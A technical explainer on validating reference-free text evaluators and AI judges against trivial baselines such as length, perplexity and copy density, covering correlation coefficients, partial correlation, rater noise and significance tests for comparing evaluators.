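# Testing whether learned reference-free evaluators rely on surface features by comparing them with trivial baselines

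## Reference-free evaluators and how they are validated

A reference-free evaluator is a trained model that scores generated text, such as a summary, a translation or a chatbot's reply, using only that text and the input it was generated from. The alternatives are expensive because people must either rate every output or write a model answer, called a reference, for each input so that a program can measure how closely the output resembles it. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) add in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that many tasks need several references per input, because the same content can be worded equally well in many ways, and that references for open conversation are hard to write.

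Researchers usually validate a reference-free evaluator by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. This evidence is weaker if a trivial measure, such as text length or the share of words copied from the input, correlates with human scores about as well. Researchers can check this by computing the trivial measure on the same data and comparing the two correlations.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) represents an evaluator as a function F(x, y) that takes an input x and an output y and returns a number. The number should be high when y has a desired property, called the target property. Reference-based scoring needs a third argument, the reference y\*. For example, BLEU, a long-established measure for translations, counts the short word sequences that y shares with y\*.

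Suppose the target property is faithfulness, x is a news article about a factory that will close in March with the loss of 200 jobs, and y is a summary that puts the loss at 2,000. A good evaluator gives y a low score because the article does not support that figure. A reference summary would help little, since it might not mention the jobs, and the faulty summary shares nearly all its words with a correct one. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) are otherwise critical of scoring without references, but they see no obvious benefit in a reference for judging faithfulness.

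### The main kinds of evaluator

Entailment classifiers judge a summary faithful if the article implies it. FactCC is a version of the language model BERT trained for this task on article–summary pairs made automatically by altering sentences from the articles. DAE, a related classifier, applies the test to individual grammatical links between words.

Question-answering checks generate questions from one text and look for the answers in the other. QuestEval, a measure for summaries, does this in both directions and scores the summary by the proportion of questions that the other text answers correctly. The method's reliability is limited by the quality of its questions and its question-answering model.

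Regressors learn to predict the score that a human rater would give. COMET-QE, a translation evaluator, uses a multilingual encoder to turn the source sentence and the translation into vectors, combines the vectors, and fits the result to human ratings. This approach is common in translation because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects new ratings and runs a competition for evaluators every year. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska et al., 2025) describes Google's 2025 entry, which has reference-free, reference-based and hybrid versions that differ only in their training examples.

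Reward models come from chatbot training. People compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and mark the better one. The model learns a score r(x, y) such that the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) predicts how likely people are to prefer y₁. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, so the reward model's mistakes affect what the chatbot learns as well as how systems are ranked.

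A prompted AI judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a task in ordinary words and asked for a score, without any special training. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal judge entered at WMT in 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, rates each passage of a translation without having to list errors or justify the score. In *North Small Translate*, a report on a translation model from Cohere, Kocmi, Berard and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rate adequacy (whether the translation carries the meaning of the source) and fluency separately, then averaged the two.

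### Validation against human scores

To validate an evaluator F, researchers collect human scores H(x, y) for a set of outputs and measure how well F agrees with H. In most of the 2025 WMT data, for example, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then scored it on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good" (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

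Example-level validation computes a correlation over single outputs. Three coefficients are standard:

- Pearson's r measures how close the points (F, H) lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations.
- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of raw scores.
- Kendall's τ looks at every pair of outputs. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that F and H put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.

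Suppose five summaries have human scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an evaluator gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The order is perfect, so Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both 1, but Pearson's r is 0.91 because the last score breaks the linear pattern. If the evaluator instead swaps two neighbouring summaries, one of the ten pairs is in the wrong order, and τ falls to 0.8 and ρ to 0.9. Lavie and colleagues point out that the rank-based measures ignore the size of differences. Pearson's r takes size into account, but it assumes a constant slope and a few outliers can dominate it.

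System-level validation compares whole systems rather than individual outputs. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of system pairs that the evaluator ranks in the same order as human raters. With 16 systems there are 120 pairs, and random guessing gets about half of them right. WMT now uses a refinement called soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares the statistical confidence that one system beats the other under the evaluator's scores with the confidence under the human ratings.

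An evaluator's accuracy can differ widely between comparing systems and judging single outputs. In the 2025 WMT results, averaged over 14 language pairs, GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.849 at system level, in the top group. On single passages its accuracy was 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, which only counts the character sequences a translation shares with its reference. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because random errors on single outputs largely cancel over a few hundred of them. Errors that come from a surface feature need not cancel. If one system always writes longer summaries than another, an evaluator that rewards length will favour that system on every example, and averaging will not remove the error.

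Agreement with human scores remains the standard test. WMT (2026) again ranked quality-score predictions by their correlation with human scores at both the segment and system levels. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar competition for spoken language, used a version of Kendall's τ for single segments and soft pairwise accuracy for systems. Correlations are hard to compare between papers, though. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the papers that introduced well-known metrics and found that nearly all reported good correlations, but on different tasks and datasets, with different coefficients and at different levels. Among AI judges, for instance, the Prometheus paper reported Pearson correlations on single answers, while the AlpacaEval LC paper reported a Spearman correlation over whole systems.

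*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) proposes replacing correlation with a regression that puts each metric on the human rating scale and tests how well a fitted model can predict the human consensus from it. This addresses some weaknesses of correlation coefficients, but it still measures agreement with human scores on whatever outputs the researchers collected, which is the source of the problem with surface features.

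### Why a high correlation is not enough

Ito and colleagues summarize the reasoning behind trained regressors as "if an evaluation metric correlates strongly with human judgments, it must be reliable". Durmus and colleagues give the counterexample of a hypothetical test set for dialogue evaluators in which every reply is either professional prose or ungrammatical nonsense. Judging whether a reply is good is hard, but a grammar checker would do extremely well on this set.

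In an invented example, five professional replies have human scores of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and five nonsense replies all score 1. A grammar checker that returns 1 for grammatical text and 0 for anything else has a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with these scores. It gives all five professional replies the same value, so it cannot distinguish the best from the worst. It also never receives the conversation, so it cannot detect when a polished reply answers a different question.

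Real evaluation sets are less extreme, but many of them mix weak systems with strong ones, and that gap in quality can account for much of the correlation. Oliva and colleagues cite earlier work in which word-overlap metrics were fairly good at identifying poor systems but weak at distinguishing medium outputs from good ones.

Durmus and colleagues turn the example into a definition. Write p_eval for the distribution of inputs and outputs on which researchers validate the evaluator, and p_test for a different, carefully constructed distribution. A feature S(x, y) is a spurious correlate if it correlates with H under p_eval but not under p_test. The evaluator F is spuriously correlated with S if two conditions hold:

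1. F and H are highly correlated under p_eval but not under p_test.
2. F remains correlated with S under p_test.

Both conditions are needed. An evaluator can meet condition 1 for reasons unrelated to S, for example because p_test covers topics missing from its training data. Condition 2 ties the failure to a particular feature, but an evaluator could meet condition 2 and still track the human scores well, in which case there is no problem.

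The definition cannot be applied using the original evaluation data alone. In the grammar case, evaluators that measure relevance and grammar give the same pattern of scores on p_eval, because the relevant replies are also the grammatical ones. Distinguishing them requires a test set in which relevance and grammar vary independently, for example one with equal numbers of replies that are relevant and grammatical, relevant and garbled, irrelevant and grammatical, and irrelevant and garbled. People then score the replies for relevance only, so the grammar checker's correlation with the human scores is roughly zero. If the dialogue evaluator's correlation with the human scores also drops sharply, while its correlation with the grammar checker stays high, both conditions hold. If it still agrees with the human raters, its earlier agreement with the grammar checker was harmless.

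Collecting only grammatical replies would not be enough. Such a set can show that an evaluator fails but not why, because S does not vary across the replies and so no correlation with S can be computed.

Durmus and colleagues set no rule for constructing p_test, and the choice requires a judgment about the target property. Grammar is irrelevant if the evaluator is meant to measure relevance, but it is part of a reply's overall quality, so a test set that removes its influence would be unsuitable for an evaluator of overall quality.

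The WMT challenge sets are the closest thing to p_test in regular use. Research teams submit examples designed to make evaluators fail, and the competing evaluators score them alongside the ordinary data. Lavie and colleagues report that the 2025 challenge sets showed evaluators were still susceptible to text that is fluent but semantically irrelevant, which is a more sophisticated form of the grammar checker's weakness. Automatic screening does not reliably remove the problem. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a method that generates evaluators from about 80 human-labelled examples, filters its candidates automatically, but its developers still advise having domain experts look for spuriously correlated ones that the filter misses.

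Most evaluators have no purpose-built p_test, so comparing them with a trivial baseline on existing data takes less work. Durmus and colleagues did this and found that word overlap, perplexity and length often did about as well as trained evaluators of summaries and dialogue.

### Evaluators as generation models

Deutsch and colleagues have a separate objection, which would apply even to an evaluator that ignored every surface feature. A text generator also assigns a number to each possible output y for an input x, and then searches for the output with the highest number. F(x, y) has the same form. Add a search procedure, and the evaluator becomes a generator that produces

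$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} F(x, y)$$

Scoring a system with F therefore means using one generation model to evaluate another, and the system with the best possible score is the evaluator itself. Reference-based scoring avoids this problem because no system has access to y\* when it generates its output.

Researchers searched for translations that score highly on Prism-src, which rates a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. One German test sentence says that a man is not ill but merely has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat, and the search produced a translation containing "only one powerful cat". It scored −0.4, against −1.6 for the human translation (higher is better). For COMET-QE, they generated candidates with an existing German–English system and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The selected translations scored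 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best WMT entry. By reference-based measures, the outputs optimized for either evaluator were often average or worse.

The formal equivalence is not by itself an objection to an evaluator F. Human ratings H(x, y) are also a function of input and output, so by the same argument a human rater is a generation model too. The harm comes from outputs that F scores wrongly, which a search for high scores will tend to find. The experiments do show such errors, though Deutsch and colleagues had to use other automatic measures as their standard of quality because fresh human ratings were too expensive. They also discuss an earlier study of Prism-src that found no sign that a preference for similar systems harmed its rankings. They argue that the preference still exists, because when they scored systems by similarity to Prism-src's own best outputs, the results correlated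 at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores.

They recommend using reference-free evaluators to diagnose what a system does, not to measure progress on a task. At least in translation, researchers have done the opposite. Kocmi and colleagues use their reference-free judge to produce the main score for a new model, arguing that strong language models' ratings now match human ratings better than the older trained metrics' scores do.

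## Choosing and computing the trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is informative only if it lacks information needed to judge the target property. Durmus and colleagues chose length and perplexity as baselines for dialogue for this reason. Like the grammar checker, neither uses the conversation, so a good reply and a bad one can score the same on both.

Word overlap plays the same role for faithfulness. Suppose an article says "The factory will close in March". One summary reads "The factory will shut in March" and another "The factory will expand in March". Both copy the same five words and change one, so a score that depends only on the copied words is the same for both, even though the first summary is faithful and the second contradicts the article.

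Overlap is a less informative baseline for relevance, meaning whether a summary contains the main ideas of its source. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, built an untrained relevance score from overlap. It weights word sequences by how distinctive they are of the source document, sums the weights of those that appear in the summary, and penalizes long summaries, since otherwise a copy of the whole document would score best. They compared it with Gemini 1.5 Flash as a prompted judge, using system-level Spearman correlations with human relevance ratings. The untrained score reached 0.78 on scientific papers and 0.71 on government reports, against 0.76 and 0.63 for the judge. On news, the judge reached 0.88 and the untrained score 0.67. The similar results on long documents are weak evidence against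 the judge, because a summary that contains the source's distinctive terms probably does contain some of its main ideas. Each long-document set also had only 12 systems, so differences of this size could be noise.

### Length and perplexity

Length is the number of words or tokens in the output, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For summaries, researchers can also use the compression ratio, the length of the source divided by the length of the summary. A 600-word article with a 30-word summary has a compression ratio of 20.

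Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For an output y made up of tokens t₁ to t_m, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, so the baseline score is normally the negative of perplexity.

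Perplexity is a rather poor measure of fluency. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, computed GPT-2 perplexity for 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Short passages tended to have much higher perplexity than long ones. In one case, two sentences about Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined. Repeating the last ten tokens of every passage twelve times cut the average perplexity from 412 to about 5, although it made the text worse. In a slightly different sample, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

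Perplexity is therefore partly a measure of length, especially for texts under about 100 tokens, which include most chat replies. Anyone who reports a perplexity baseline should also report length. A few extreme texts can also dominate the raw perplexity values, so ranks or logarithms are safer.

A context-blind perplexity baseline also has to be computed from the answer alone. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges prefer English answers merely because they find them more predictable. It computed each answer's perplexity with the question included in the language model's input, and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judges' preferences. Including the question suited the paper's purpose, but it lowers the perplexity of answers that follow naturally from the question, so the measure contains information about the context.

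Perplexity is worth including as a baseline when the evaluator is a language model. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than expert annotators did. Its ratings also fell as the perplexity of the source document rose, while the experts' ratings showed no such correlation. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), evaluators based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 overrated probable sentences and underrated improbable ones relative to human scores. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges' choices changed with the perplexity of the responses, whether or not the judge had written one of them.

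### Coverage and density

Coverage and density measure how much a summary copies from its source. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) introduced both in *Newsroom*, a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries. The calculation starts by dividing the summary into copied fragments and new words:

1. Start at the first word of the summary and find the longest run of words from that point that also appears, in the same order and without gaps, in the article.
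2. If there is such a run, record it as a fragment and move to the word after it. A single word can be a fragment.
3. If there is none, count the word as new and move on by one.
4. Repeat until the summary ends.

Let C(x, y) be the fragments that summary y copies from article x, |f| the number of words in fragment f, and |y| the number of words in the summary. Then

$$\text{coverage}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f \in C(x,y)} |f| \qquad \text{density}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f \in C(x,y)} |f|^2$$

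Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, averaged over all the words in the summary, with new words counting as zero.

A 10-word summary with copied fragments of 6 and 2 words has a coverage of (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8 and a density of (36 + 4)/10 = 4.0. With four copied fragments of 2 words each, its coverage would still be 0.8, but its density would fall to (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/10 = 1.6. Grusky and colleagues wanted a measure that captures this difference because a summary can rearrange individual words from an article to express something the article doesn't.

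The two factory summaries above both have a coverage of 0.83 and a density of 2.2, so neither measure can tell them apart.

Coverage tends to be high for any summary, since words like "the" and "in" appear in almost every article. Density has no fixed upper limit and, like perplexity, partly measures length. A summary copied from the article in one piece has a density equal to its length, so a 50-word copy scores 50 and a 10-word copy scores 10.

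### Baselines in order of strength

It makes sense to start with the weakest baselines, because a match by a weak baseline is the easiest to interpret.

The weakest baseline is a constant score. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of fabricated content, includes one baseline that flags every answer and another that always predicts the more common label. Flagging every answer gives a recall of 1.0 because it misses no fabrication. Always predicting the more common label gives an accuracy equal to that label's share of the data, so if 80% of answers are sound, approving every answer is 80% accurate. Both baselines get exactly 0.5, the chance level, on AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. For correlation, the chance level is zero, the average for a random score.

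The next baseline is a single feature, such as length, perplexity or density, with nothing fitted except perhaps whether higher or lower values count as better. The one after that combines features into one score, as Durmus and colleagues did with perplexity and length for dialogue. A common way to combine them is linear regression, which uses human scores to choose a weight for each feature.

A small classifier can also learn interactions, for example that heavy copying matters more in long summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a neural network with two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 units, to predict whether humans had labelled a summary as factual. Its inputs were:

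- the overlap in word pairs between summary and source
- the share of the summary's named entities that appear in the source
- the shares of words and of sentences that are new
- the ratio of source length to summary length
- the similarity between each summary sentence and its closest source sentence, according to BERT

The BERT similarity is a questionable choice for a trivial baseline because BERT's representations contain some information about meaning, so the classifier might detect some errors that word counts would miss. This matters less for Ramprasad and Wallace's main use of the classifier, which was to sort summaries into easy and hard cases for the real evaluators.

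The strongest kind of trivial baseline is a partial-input model, a full neural evaluator trained with part of the input hidden. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a study of how to rank translation evaluators, used three, called sentinel metrics. One is given the translation without the source, another only the source, and the third only the reference translation. A partial-input model can learn patterns that nobody thought to list as features, but if it matches an evaluator, researchers still have to find out which ones it used. A source-only model is easier to interpret because it must give every translation of a sentence the same score.

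### Fitting and selecting baselines fairly

A baseline fitted on human scores from the evaluation dataset has an advantage over the many evaluators trained without such scores. FactCC, for example, was trained on automatically altered sentences rather than human ratings. Suppose a researcher fits a regression on length and density to half of the human scores in a dataset, then compares it with FactCC on the other half. If the regression predicts them better, surface features may be enough to predict the scores, or the regression may have done better only because it was fitted to the same annotators' scores of the same systems.

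To make the comparison fair, the researcher could continue FactCC's training on the same labels or fit the baseline on different data. Using the labels to rescale FactCC's scores would not be enough, because a positive linear rescaling leaves all three standard correlation coefficients unchanged. Ramprasad and Wallace used different data, training their classifier mostly on summaries from older models and keeping the test datasets separate. The sentinel metrics were trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022, the same kind of data used to train translation evaluators, so that comparison is fairly even.

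A single feature mostly avoids the problem, but someone still has to decide whether higher values count as better or worse, and for length this can vary. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors for question answering, found that incorrect answers tended to be longer, while Gigant and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who rated summaries without a reference tended to favour longer ones. The choice should be based on other data or made before looking at the test scores.

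A separate bias arises when researchers try several baselines on the test set and report the best. *The Illusion of Progress* tested three length baselines on answers from two language models, with GPT-4o mini deciding which answers were correct. Two of the baselines use ten sampled answers to each question. Their average AUROC over three datasets was:

| Baseline | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
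| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The standard deviation of answer length was the best of the three baselines on Llama and the worst on Mistral. If a report gave only the best baseline for each model, the scores would be 0.751 and 0.713, and a reader might conclude that length reliably comes close to semantic entropy, an established detector that scored 0.773 and 0.732. Choosing the standard deviation on Llama and testing it on Mistral would have given 0.610. The standard deviation is also less trivial than it looks, because a model whose answers to one question vary widely in length is probably unsure of the answer, and semantic entropy is meant to detect the same uncertainty.

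Chance alone produces some of this bias. With 300 outputs, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.05. If three independent baselines all have a true correlation of 0.3, the highest observed correlation will be about 0.34 on average, and with ten it will be about 0.38. Real baselines overlap, so the inflation is usually smaller.

This criticism applies to Durmus and colleagues, who for dialogue compare the trained evaluators with the "best spurious correlate" on each dataset. That was perplexity on one dataset and the combined score on the other two. But they also report the results for every baseline, so readers can see how much depends on the choice. Researchers could also name one baseline in advance or choose it on a separate validation set. Choosing a baseline by its test score also affects significance tests, which normally assume that nobody did so.

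### Having a language model build the baseline

Good baselines take work to build, and researchers have little incentive to build one that might match their own method. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to build them. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that had each presented a new deep learning method in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. The model received the training data and wrote one script per attempt. Each script could run for up to 30 minutes and could not use a graphics processor or any pretrained model.

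They measured the results by simple baseline strength:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{DL}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Here M is the score on the task's own metric, "DL" is the published deep learning method, and the trivial predictor is a constant or a fixed rule. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the published method. Over the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The typical baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. Of 180 attempts, 23 failed to produce usable predictions, and counting these as zero would lower the mean to 79.6%.

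These tasks involve predicting things like how strongly a protein binds a drug, not evaluating text. The correct answers are mostly measurements or calculations rather than human ratings. Some of the baselines were also not simple. The prompt asked for a "reasonable" baseline, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural network library.

The strength ratio can also be used for text. When Durmus and colleagues ranked summarization systems, the trained evaluator DAE had a pairwise accuracy of 80.39%, compared with 81.01% for density and 56.54% for coverage. With random guessing (50%) as the floor, density has a strength of 31.01/30.39 = 1.02 and coverage 6.54/30.39 = 0.22. The choice of floor matters a lot, because coverage would have a misleadingly high strength of 0.70 if measured from 0%. The ratio is also unhelpful when the evaluator is barely better than chance,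 because a baseline can then reach a strength of 1 while barely beating chance too.

Ellington and colleagues' results also give some idea of how much fitting and selection matter. On a smaller set of nine tasks, median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and training data, 0.62 with a tenth of the training rows, and 0.17 with no training data. This suggests labels can account for most of a fitted baseline's strength. Selection had less effect. In the main experiment, the median attempt had a mean strength of 0.88. Choosing each task's attempt by validation score raised this to 0.92, only about 0.01 below the result of choosing by test score.

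For text evaluators, the language model should receive only a table of surface features, or only the outputs without their inputs, along with human scores from a separate dataset. Ellington and colleagues had no reason to impose this restriction, but without it the model might build another good evaluator, and a match would then be no evidence of reliance on surface features.

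## Comparing evaluator, baseline and human scores

Three pairwise correlations describe how the evaluator's scores (F), the trivial baseline's scores (B) and the human scores (H) relate to each other. All three should use the same outputs and the same coefficient.

- r_FH, evaluator with humans, is the usual validation result.
- r_BH, baseline with humans, shows how much agreement a surface feature can earn on this dataset.
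- r_FB, evaluator with baseline, shows how far the two favour the same outputs.

If an evaluator and a baseline correlate equally well with human scores, the tie is hard to interpret without r_FB, the correlation between the evaluator and the baseline. For example, if their correlations with human scores, r_FH and r_BH, are both 0.40, r_FB can be anything from −0.68 to 1. At 1, the evaluator's scores are the baseline's scores on another scale. Near zero, the two pick up different things that human raters reward.

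Durmus and colleagues reported all three correlations, including the one between evaluator and baseline (r_FB). On news summaries, DAE correlated at 0.38 with human faithfulness scores and at 0.76 with density, the measure of copying. FactCC correlated at 0.36 with the human scores and at 0.59 with density. Density predicted the human scores about as well as DAE did. Durmus and colleagues took the high correlations with density as a sign that both evaluators may rely on copying.

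### How much the evaluator adds

Partial correlation measures the agreement between evaluator and humans that the baseline cannot account for. To compute it, fit a straight line that predicts F from B and keep the errors, do the same for H, and correlate the two sets of errors. The result depends only on the three correlations:

$$r_{FH \cdot B} = \frac{r_{FH} - r_{FB}\, r_{BH}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{FB}^2)(1 - r_{BH}^2)}}$$

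The joint R-squared is the share of the variance in human scores that a linear regression on both F and B explains:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_{FH}^2 + r_{BH}^2 - 2\, r_{FH}\, r_{BH}\, r_{FB}}{1 - r_{FB}^2}$$

Here are two invented cases in which evaluator and baseline tie at 0.40:

| | Overlapping pair | Separate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with humans | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Baseline with humans | 0.40 | 0.40 |
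| Evaluator with baseline | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Evaluator's partial correlation | 0.165 | 0.395 |
| R-squared, baseline alone | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| R-squared, both together | 0.183 | 0.291 |

Adding the evaluator to the baseline explains only another 2.3% of the variance in human scores in the overlapping pair, but another 13.1% in the separate pair, nearly as much as the baseline explains by itself. The tie at 0.40 alone does not show this difference between the two evaluators.

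The same formulas roughly estimate how much DAE and FactCC add to density. If density's correlation with the human scores is also 0.38, DAE's partial correlation is about 0.15 and FactCC's is about 0.18. FactCC has the lower plain correlation but seems to add slightly more, because it correlates less with density.

The baseline's partial correlation with human scores, holding the evaluator constant, is also worth computing. If r_FH is 0.60, r_BH is 0.40 and r_FB is 0.67, the baseline's partial correlation is about zero and the evaluator's is 0.49, so the evaluator contains everything useful in the baseline and more. A high r_FB is therefore not a fault in itself. These correlations cannot show whether the evaluator actually uses the feature, which is a causal question.

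Partial correlation removes only what the baseline measures. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rose with the temperature. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats, the spurious correlation remained 92% of the time.

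Perplexity is a similarly rough measure of fluency. An evaluator that measures only fluency might produce scores that correlate at 0.8 with true fluency. If human scores correlate with true fluency at 0.5, r_FH is 0.40. If perplexity correlates with true fluency at 0.63, controlling for perplexity leaves the evaluator a partial correlation of 0.29, whereas controlling for true fluency would leave zero. More data would not help, since Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives become more common as samples grow.

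Length doesn't have this problem, because anyone can measure it exactly. But if raters dislike both very short and very long answers, a straight line misses most of the effect of length, and the regression needs a squared term or a set of length bands.

A partial correlation above zero is fairly weak evidence that an evaluator measures its target property. The evaluator may be relying on a different surface feature from the baseline, or measuring the same one more accurately.

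### Noise in the human scores

Raters often disagree, which adds noise to the human scores. *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2015) lists low agreement between annotators as one of three obstacles to validating evaluators on single translations. The noise lowers r_FH and r_BH but does not affect r_FB, so comparing r_FB with the other two is risky.

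Treat each human score as H = T + e, where T is the score that a very large panel would give on average and e is random error. The error does not change the covariance between F and H on average, because it is unrelated to F. It does increase the variance of H, which is in the denominator of the correlation. The reliability α_H is the share of the variance in H that comes from T, and

$$r_{FH} = r_{FT}\sqrt{\alpha_H}$$

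A computed feature has no such error. Counting the words in a summary twice gives the same number, so its reliability is 1.

Suppose an evaluator correlates at 0.90 with T, and length correlates at 0.60 with T because better answers in this dataset tend to be longer. If the evaluator has no other connection with length, the two correlate at 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlations with them are half the true ones, 0.45 for the evaluator and 0.30 for length. The evaluator then correlates more with length (0.54) than with the human scores (0.45), although it doesn't rely on length.

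Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses the effect:

$$r_{FT} = \frac{r_{FH}}{\sqrt{\alpha_F\, \alpha_H}}$$

Here α_F is the evaluator's reliability. It is 1 for a classifier that always returns the same score for the same text, and lower for an AI judge whose rating changes from run to run. In the example, 0.45/√0.25 recovers the true value of 0.90. To estimate α_H, researchers can correlate two independent ratings of the same outputs. Averaging the ratings of k raters raises the reliability from α to kα/(1 + (k − 1)α), so three raters with individual reliabilities of 0.25 have a combined reliability of 0.50.

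This can be used to check whether noise could explain a high r_FB. If an evaluator and a baseline are related only through true quality, then r_FB = r_FH r_BH/α_H. For DAE and density, again taking density's correlation with humans as 0.38, the equation holds only if α_H is 0.38 × 0.38/0.76 = 0.19. That would be very low for ratings by careful annotators, so noise probably doesn't fully explain DAE's correlation with density. DAE's higher correlation with density (0.76) than with humans (0.38) is much weaker evidence of this.

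Corrected correlations can be unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a psychology paper, simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. The correction also assumes that errors are random. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that correlated errors can raise a correlation instead of lowering it. This could easily happen with text. If tired raters score long answers too generously, the scores from the length baseline and any evaluator that favours length will correlate with the raters' errors.

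Another option is to score human raters the same way as the evaluator. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, correlated each rating of an image caption with the average of the other ratings of that caption, then compared evaluators with this human score. They warn against treating it as a ceiling. On two test sets, three AI judges scored significantly above it, which is possible because a single rating is noisy.

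Noise shrinks r_FH and r_BH by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but the gap between them narrows and a real difference becomes harder to detect. In the length example, the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

### Testing the difference

Showing that the evaluator is better than the baseline requires a test of the difference between their correlations with human scores, r_FH − r_BH. A common mistake is to test each correlation against zero and conclude that the evaluator is better because only its correlation is significant. With 120 outputs, a correlation of 0.180 is significant at the 5% level and 0.179 is not, as García-Pérez (2024) points out in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*.

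The two correlations share the human scores, so they are not independent. The Williams test allows for this by including r_FB:

$$t = (r_{FH} - r_{BH})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{FB})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \bar{r}^2(1-r_{FB})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_{FB}^2 - r_{FH}^2 - r_{BH}^2 + 2\, r_{FB}\, r_{FH}\, r_{BH}$$

where n is the number of outputs and r̄ is the average of r_FH and r_BH. Researchers compare t with Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

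The test is more sensitive when the evaluator's scores correlate strongly with the baseline's, because chance variation in the sample then affects both in similar ways. For example, over 300 outputs, an evaluator might correlate with human scores at 0.48 and a baseline at 0.40. If r_FB is 0.75, t is 2.22 and the two-sided p-value is 0.03. If r_FB is 0.10, t is 1.22 and p is 0.23.

*Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) introduced this test to translation evaluation and applied it to the 2012 WMT results. Only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU showed a significant improvement, and no evaluator significantly beat BLEU in every language pair. TerrorCat had the highest Pearson correlation for Spanish–English but was not significantly better than the next four evaluators.

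The Williams test assumes normally distributed scores. García-Pérez simulated ten tests of this kind and preferred the Williams test for normal data. With strongly skewed (lognormal) data, however, the Williams test gave far too many false positives, and larger samples made this worse. Length and raw perplexity are often skewed in this way, which is another reason to take their logarithms or use a method that doesn't assume normality.

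The paired bootstrap is one such method:

1. Draw inputs at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Do the same for systems.
2. Collect the evaluator, baseline and human scores for the outputs that those systems produced for those inputs.
3. Compute r_FH − r_BH on this sample, along with the partial correlation if wanted.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

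Drawing single outputs instead would treat 16 summaries of one article as unrelated, and the interval would probably be too narrow.

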